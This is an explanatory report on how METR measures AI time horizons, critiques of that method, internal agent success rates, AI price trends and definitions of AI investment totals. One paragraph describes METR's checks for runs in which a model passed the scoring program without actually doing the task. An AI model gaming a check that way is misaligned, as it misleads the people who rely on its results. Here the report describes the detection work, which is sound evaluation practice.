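Time horizons are measured in the hours a human expert would take, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can run unattended for 12 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would revise repeatedly. They might finish a 12-hour task in a few hours. An agent that ran for a week could still have a short time horizon if it failed at anything complicated.

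The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

The experts start with little or no knowledge of the project, and METR generally gives them the same instructions as the model, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

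"Half the time" is ambiguous too. It could mean that a model completes every task of a given length on half of its attempts, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, was in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

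*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same tendency across 26 models. If a model's repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, according to METR's curves. The actual share was 83%. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mostly on how many different tasks METR has.

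### Tasks, people and runs

Version 1.1 of the task suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Of which public | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 | Very short software tasks |
| HCAST | 157 | 28 | Mainly software, machine learning and cyber security |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 5 | Machine-learning research engineering |

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and work as quickly as they can. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task usually gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't obtain valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

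To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results. The staff try out different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix any technical faults. They then launch the six runs per task, with limits on time and tokens. (Alexander Barry, who examined the statistics for METR in March 2026, says eight is typical.) A program scores each run as a pass or a fail.

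METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which a model satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. Several people then decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out may have been able to finish with more.

### Reading a time horizon off the curve

METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$ is

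$$p = \sigma\big(\beta \times (\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the ECI formula. The fit determines two numbers for each model. One is $h$, the 50% time horizon: when $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The other is the slope $\beta$, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% time horizon, set $p$ to 0.8 and solve for $t$:

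$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported when METR published them. These two figures imply a slope of $\ln 4 / \ln(137/25) \approx 0.815$, and the slope gives the rest of the curve:

| Human completion time | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
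| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve is shallow, so GPT-5's 50% time horizon is more than five times its 80% time horizon, and the curve still predicts success on a quarter of tasks that take a full working day. The 80% figure is therefore more relevant to anyone who needs a model to be reliable, but METR has less direct evidence for it. Both figures come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, as METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains, so a change at one end of the curve affects the other. A model that gets better at very long tasks, and no worse at anything else, can have a shorter 80% time horizon as a result, because the curve becomes flatter.

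METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely.

### From a seven-month to a four-month doubling time

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fitted much less well than an exponential curve. They estimated each model's time horizon without using its release date, so the exponential growth isn't built into the estimates.

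In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* that the doubling time for time horizons had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025.

By then the suite was running short of difficult tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On this suite, the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year instead of a little over threefold. The new tasks can't fully explain the faster rate, because Greenblatt had already found a doubling time of four and a half months with the old ones. The rate also depends on the period chosen, since a trend that starts in 2019 averages the fast recent years with slower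 earlier ones.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely, so any date extrapolated from the chart depends heavily on the choice of curve.

### How the suite saturated

Even version 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The corrected estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both upper limits are well beyond the longest task, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on tasks the model attempted.

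The correction removed a penalty on steep slopes that METR had included in its fitting procedure by mistake. The penalty made the fitted curves flatter. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty had therefore lengthened the time horizons of the strongest models and tended to shorten those of the weakest. Removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The mistake had made less difference when the suite had plenty of tasks that models couldn't do.

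The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*. The two models' intervals overlap across almost all of the range from 5 to 20 hours. They don't settle which model is better, and the suite gave little information about the size of the improvement.

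In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and added the warning about measurements above that level. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described that measurement as the chart's final point. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both set records on the ECI, came out between May and October.

METR continued to evaluate new models, but with different evidence. In September it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on one task, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. The judgment may well be right, but it doesn't give a number of hours to plot on a chart.

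### How much the analysis matters

In his March note, Barry tested how much reasonable changes to the method would affect the results. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to such choices because it then had the longest time horizon.

In one test, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper, which nearly doubled the 80% time horizon, to more than two hours.

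Barry also compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve. He left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and used it to predict the results on the missing ones. The method that gave every model the same slope predicted those results best. Using it, Barry estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the published estimate. At a doubling time of four months, the difference equals about two months of progress.

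The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. When Barry excluded the 34 public tasks from the suite of 228, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, or almost five hours. The difference came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time, compared with between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. He thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

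The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than they appear, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if the people who attempted it happened to be slow. This tends to exaggerate the 50% time horizons of the strongest models.

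To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added artificial errors to the human times, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times with no error. The average effect was large, but it varied widely between simulations. Doubling the noise left the time horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
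|---|---|
| METR's first estimate, with the mistaken penalty | about 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these results lie within METR's published interval, the last one barely. But every change in the table lowers the estimate, so the true value for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be below 12 hours than the published figure suggests. The 80% time horizons generally rose, by up to a factor of 2. Moss argues that METR's 80% time horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

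### Are all doublings equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then require the same gain in ability as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible function $f$:

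$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a model's ability, and $\beta$ and $f$ are the same for all models. The function $f$ can be curved but never decreases as tasks get longer. METR assumes the special case in which $f$ is a straight line.

The fitted function is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task is only slightly harder for models than a 3-minute one. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon with a fairly small improvement, but the next tenfold increase requires a much bigger improvement.

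Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend improves predictions. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. On all 12 measures, their two new methods did better than a version of METR's curve with a common slope. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

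The finding therefore affects the middle of METR's chart more than its recent end. Some of the apparent progress from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the 15-minute models that followed came more from a change in units than from greater ability. The four-month doubling time depends mainly on later models, so this problem affects it less.

The chart also tracks models' ability more accurately than it tracks the length of tasks they can complete. Nguyen and Fithian took each model's ability $\alpha$ from one of their new fits, rescaled it and compared it with METR's published time horizons. The rescaled abilities matched METR's figures almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. Where the relationship between difficulty and time is curved, METR's straight-line assumption gives a figure that tracks ability well but is not quite the length of task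 that a model completes half the time.

### The trend is firmer than the hours

METR treats each human time as exactly known when it calculates a time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation with the uncertainty in those times included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. He also calculated that every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. He didn't detect such an error, but METR has too few attempts per task to rule it out.

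An error of that kind would hardly affect the doubling time. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every time horizon halves, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves down without changing its slope. In all the variations that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about how fast time horizons have grown while being unsure whether the latest one is 6 hours or 14.

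Accounting for failed human attempts had a larger effect, raising time horizons by 28–47%. METR's averages include only people who finished, so a task that half of the experts failed looks easier than it was. Barry had listed this problem but not tested it. The adjustment might largely offset his correction for errors in the human times, which lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%.

Some errors could still change the slope. If METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled experts, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks. METR's estimates would then understate recent models' time horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for the data he would need.

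### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR presented new results and tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

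Longer tasks are the obvious remedy for saturation, but it is harder to measure how long humans take to complete them. A 100-hour task would occupy an expert for two and a half working weeks, and METR would want several experts to attempt it. Newsroom America reports that the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and Barry's analysis found experts' estimates to be the less accurate kind of human time.

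Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the straight part of their function might not extend to longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, time horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in the models. If difficulty rises more steeply, time horizons could stall while models keep improving. METR can check for either by estimating the difficulty of the new tasks from the models' results and comparing those estimates with the human times, but only once models fail enough of the tasks to show which are harder.

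## Whether time horizons predict performance on real work

Time horizons interest forecasters mainly because of this argument:

1. Models complete longer and longer test tasks, with the length recently doubling about every four months.
2. The test tasks resemble valuable work, so a model that can do one can do the other.
3. Therefore, models will soon do long stretches of real work without help.

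The evidence for the first premise is good, even though individual estimates are uncertain. The second is more doubtful and could be wrong in two ways. Real work may be harder than the tests by a constant factor, in which case the conclusion still comes true, but later. At a four-month doubling time, a tenfold gap delays it by about 13 months. Or models may improve more slowly at real work than on tests, in which case the gap keeps growing and no constant adjustment will correct the forecast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves open which kind of gap exists.

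### What the tests leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic scoring, which is one reason METR denies that an eight-hour time horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's original paper lists further differences, which Witkin quotes at length in the Transformer essay *Against the METR graph*. In METR's tasks, the model never has to work with or against other agents. Few tasks limit a resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

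METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task that takes people at least a minute. Models did worse on the messier tasks, and none passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating that low success rate as METR's main result. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about today's models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also found that success on the messier half was rising about as fast as on the cleaner half, which suggests a constant gap. Even the messiest tasks had to be ones a program could score, so they are very different from an ordinary job.

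METR found that scores drop substantially when humans, rather than programs, assess the whole result. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Pass rates don't include the time someone then needs to repair that code.

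There is also reason to expect slower progress outside the tests, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt quickly and cheaply. As METR pointed out in 2025, benchmark tasks nearly always allow this. They therefore overrepresent the work that developers can most easily train models to do.

### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Yet ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the bar must be lower than actual usefulness. The raters know this work well because it is their own job, but their grades are too coarse to show whether ability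 is doubling every four months or every twelve.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR most likely used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) had also used to test Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI, it contains 560 texts that each take a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments on seven dimensions, including strength and correctness. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. There are only 2,140 expert ratings, about 1.5 per argument, so the average is often one person's rating, and even an excellent judge would score below 100. This noise lowers people's scores too, so it probably doesn't explain why the models did worse.

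A single model can perform much better on software tasks than on open-ended research. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

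### Whose hours the chart counts

Witkin mainly objects to METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. For the original chart, METR had 286 successful human attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, mostly from engineers in its employees' professional network. METR paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argues that anyone unlikely to win the speed bonus earned more by working slowly. The engineers were also new to the projects. METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster on problems from METR's own code than the people it paid for comparison.

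Errors that changed all the human times by the same factor would not affect the doubling time. Witkin argues that the errors are larger for long tasks, because specialists would save more time on those than on short ones, so using specialists' times would make the trend less steep. He may be right, but the effect is limited. If specialists saved nothing on a one-minute task and were ten times as fast on a ten-hour one, progress from one minute to ten hours would become progress from one minute to one hour, which is about six doublings instead of nine. The doubling time would lengthen from four months to a little over six.

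Witkin's other statistical objection is weaker. He expects that confidence intervals would be enormous if they included the uncertainty in human completion times, but they widened only slightly when ErnestScribbler included it. Witkin also estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks were public or had public solutions, so models may have seen them in training. Barry's test without the public tasks only partly addresses this concern, because a task that METR keeps private can still have a solution online.

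METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay. foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a co-author has defended the paper's central findings against methodological criticism.

### Other kinds of work

METR's 2025 study of other domains is the best evidence that the trend in time horizons isn't peculiar to METR's own tasks. METR estimated them from existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

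| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate, so the gap looks constant. Self-driving seems to be improving at a different rate, and it was the only domain where the data came from real use rather than a benchmark. That is a bad sign for the second premise, although one example can't establish a pattern.

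Time horizons don't fit some kinds of work. The length of a video hardly affects how often models answer questions about it correctly, so METR declined to give a time horizon for these questions. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

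AI developers can observe how agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) groups the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need, and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. It excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably removes many tasks that require judgement, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for research work as a whole.

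On 18 November, OpenAI published newer figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows below come from drawing METR's curve through the two success rates, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
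| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% time horizon barely changed, but this estimate is less certain because it lies far below the range of the data. OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the period, so some of the improvement could come from choosing tasks better.

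Performance also depends on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The average success rate over such different work falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% time horizon is short even if agents are very reliable at some of the work.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which may explain why it can do longer tasks than a 50% time horizon of about two hours would suggest. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. A time horizon measures unaided work, so it can understate what a researcher and an agent get done together.

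### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the companies' internal data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly mislead people about real work. METR's main chart had stopped in May, and Naam estimated later time horizons from ECI scores. At 80% success, his estimates for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. For the strongest model on 1 September, he estimates 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

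Those ratios imply internal time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first is close to the 16 minutes in the table above. Naam takes Google's figure from the company's material on Gemini 4. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and states that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated.

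Naam lists three objections to his comparison, and one of them, that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, seems right. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour in February. Doubling every four months would have brought the best model to about four hours by September, so Naam's 26.7 hours is more than six times what METR's trend implies. Much of the 133-fold gap may therefore come from the conversion, which probably inflates the 33-fold gap as well.

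Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. That could help explain the larger ratios, which use the strongest model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

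The third objection is that some of the tasks in the internal data may be impossible. Researchers can ask an agent to fix something that nobody could fix with the access it has, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% time horizon. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80% success. If 19% were impossible, it would have to complete nearly 99% of the others, which would shorten the agent's 80% time horizon almost 40-fold on a curve with GPT-5's slope. That alone could account for Naam's ratio of 33.

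If the same 19% of tasks were impossible, the 50% time horizon would shorten by a factor of only 1.8, which is less than the observed gap. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, more than five times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data, even though OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, by October. Impossible tasks can therefore explain much of the gap at 80% but not all of the gap at 50%. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would help show how common impossible tasks are, because a capable agent should complete nearly all the possible ones.

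Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger than a comparison at 50% would. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so a fixed success rate holds models to a stricter standard on long tasks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that any success rate would be transformative for some goals, such as scientific breakthroughs.

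The two sets of hours may not be comparable either. METR's hours are the time a newcomer to the project would need. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, which suggests that one OpenAI hour could equal five or more METR hours if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project. In that case, agents could be doing about as well on OpenAI's work as on METR's tests. A forecaster who wants to know when AI can replace experienced researchers would still need to measure tasks in those researchers' hours. With a doubling time of four or five months, a fivefold difference would make the forecast date nine to twelve months later.

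## Prices of AI systems and totals of investment

A model that can do a researcher's work will replace the researcher only if its price is acceptable. Trackers report prices in three ways. The price per token is what a provider charges for text, usually quoted per million tokens, with separate rates for the input a customer sends and the output the model writes. The price of a fixed score is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark result. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, including any reasoning hidden from the customer.

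These can move in different directions. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that reasons before it answers. Leaving out the input tokens, the prices might be:

| | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $10 | 5,000 | 5 cents |
| New model, high effort | $4 | 30,000 | 12 cents |
| New model, low effort (same score as the old model) | $4 | 6,000 | 2.4 cents |

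The price per token has fallen by 60%, and matching the old model's score costs about half as much as before. But customers who run the new model at high effort pay 2.4 times as much per task, presumably for better answers.

Token prices are often a poor guide to what buyers actually pay. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons. That study examined cost separately from quality, so some of the models that cost more than expected may also have given better answers.

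### How Artificial Analysis measures cost

Artificial Analysis added a cost per task to its Intelligence Index in June 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, it is a weighted average over the benchmarks in the index:

$$\text{cost per task} = \sum_b w_b \times c_b$$

Here $w_b$ is a benchmark's weight in the index and $c_b$ is the model's average cost per task on that benchmark. That cost includes input, output and cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and usually charges less for. The company takes token counts from the providers and regularly measures how much input comes from the cache.

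When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure, costs ranged from $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44 on the index, to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. Claude Fable 5 therefore cost about 80 times as much per task for a score 16 points higher. Failed attempts also cost money, so a model that costs $1 per task and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success. Costs, like scores, are hard to compare across versions of the index.

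The company's "blended" token price has a similar problem. The company once weighted input and output 3:1, but now weights cached input, other input and output 7:2:1. A model priced at $3 for input and $15 for output had a blended price of $6 under the old formula. If its cached input is priced at $0.30, the new formula gives $2.31, even though the provider hasn't changed its prices.

### How fast prices fall at a fixed score

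In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. It chose a benchmark score, went through models in order of release, and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any before it. It then fitted an exponential curve to the prices. For GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the successive record holders were:

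| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted curve falls 40-fold a year. Calculated from only the first and last prices, the decline would be about 27-fold a year. The fitted decline is steeper because the curve starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

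Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, based on only four models released over seven months. The price fell about 63-fold in those months, from $7.50 to $0.12, so the 900-fold figure is an extrapolation to a full year at the same pace.

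The rate also depends on a single tie between Phi 4 and GPT-4o, which both scored 53%. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the method would have used DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead, and the rate would have been about 150-fold a year. One point is well within the measurement error, since Epoch AI's scores on this benchmark differed from Artificial Analysis' by 2.9 points on average. The median is much safer to use than the extremes.

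Later estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's benchmark data, found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI gave the same range in a February 2026 newsletter, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. The saving also depends on token prices. If GPT-5.2's tokens cost three times as much, the total cost fell about threefold instead of almost ninefold.

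The 2025 study left out reasoning models because their long outputs make token prices misleading. This may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI compared six of its price trends with the full cost of running the benchmark and found that prices and costs fell at similar rates. In the trend with the largest gap, one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked products instead of scores and found a much slower decline in prices. Prices of economy models halved every 1.10 years and those of mid-tier models every 1.55 years.

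| What stays the same | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| Product tier (Du) | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold |
| Benchmark score, total cost (*The Price of Progress*) | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Benchmark score, price per token (Epoch AI) | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50-fold |

To predict when today's best performance will become affordable, forecasters need to know how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls. They can't use that rate to estimate customer spending, because many customers will move to better models as they appear.

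Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is less optimistic about costs. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given capability soon falls and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. Both could be right, since a new capability can be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year later. The initial cost matters for forecasts of AI research because the first models able to replace a researcher may be too expensive to run in large numbers.

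### Why a list price isn't the developer's cost

A provider can charge more or less than it spends on serving a customer. According to an expert in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, people on a flat $20 subscription often use more than $20 worth of computing power. Token prices may include a profit, and developers also need revenue to pay for research. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, roughly half of it on research. A company that hosts someone else's open model has no training costs to recover, so it can charge less even for a model that is no cheaper to run.

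Falling prices don't necessarily mean that models have become cheaper to run. Epoch AI thinks lower profit margins may explain some of the fall, though it found no clear evidence of this. The difference between price and running cost also matters for Epoch AI's finding, in *Data Insights*, that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently doubled about every month. That use is valued at the prices customers pay, which OpenAI doesn't charge itself.

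### What counts as investment

Totals of "AI investment" can refer to very different kinds of money:

- **Private investment** is what investors pay for stakes in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. It includes venture capital, which goes to young companies.
- **Capital spending** is what companies pay for long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips, whether from profits or borrowed money.
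- **Announced commitments** are promises to spend, often over many years.
- **Debt** is money that companies borrow and have to repay with interest.

The AI Index's total of $581.7 billion for 2025 uses another definition of investment. Stanford HAI takes the total from the data company Quid, which adds together private investment ($344.7 billion), mergers and acquisitions ($214.4 billion), minority stakes and public share offerings. Mergers and acquisitions make up more than a third of the total. That money mostly goes to a company's previous owners and needn't add any computing power.

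The total doesn't include the capital spending of the big cloud companies. Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Commitments are even larger but less certain. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in the Stargate project by 2029. That range is so wide that the upper figure is a poor guide to actual spending.

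### Comparing the United States and China

The Index reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025. Its economy chapter gives the US total as 23.1 times China's, although the unrounded amounts give 23.0. The data cover companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few deals have a large effect on the totals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was more than three times China's total.

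The comparison leaves out Chinese government guidance funds, through which the state invests in companies. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023 (the $912 billion in Lynch's summary covers all industries). Spread evenly, the $184 billion is about $8 billion a year. Adding $8 billion to China's total for 2025 would reduce the ratio from 23 to 14, and would reduce it further if the state has recently spent above its average. Adding American public spending would change the ratio much less. Stanford HAI puts AI-related federal contracts and grants at a total of $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

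The figures also omit what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on AI from their own profits. Companies in both countries spend this way, and the American sums are very large, so the ratio for all AI spending could be higher or lower than 23. The Index's comparison is reliable evidence that American start-ups raise far more from private investors than Chinese ones do, but it doesn't measure how much each country spends on AI.

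### How one deal can count several times

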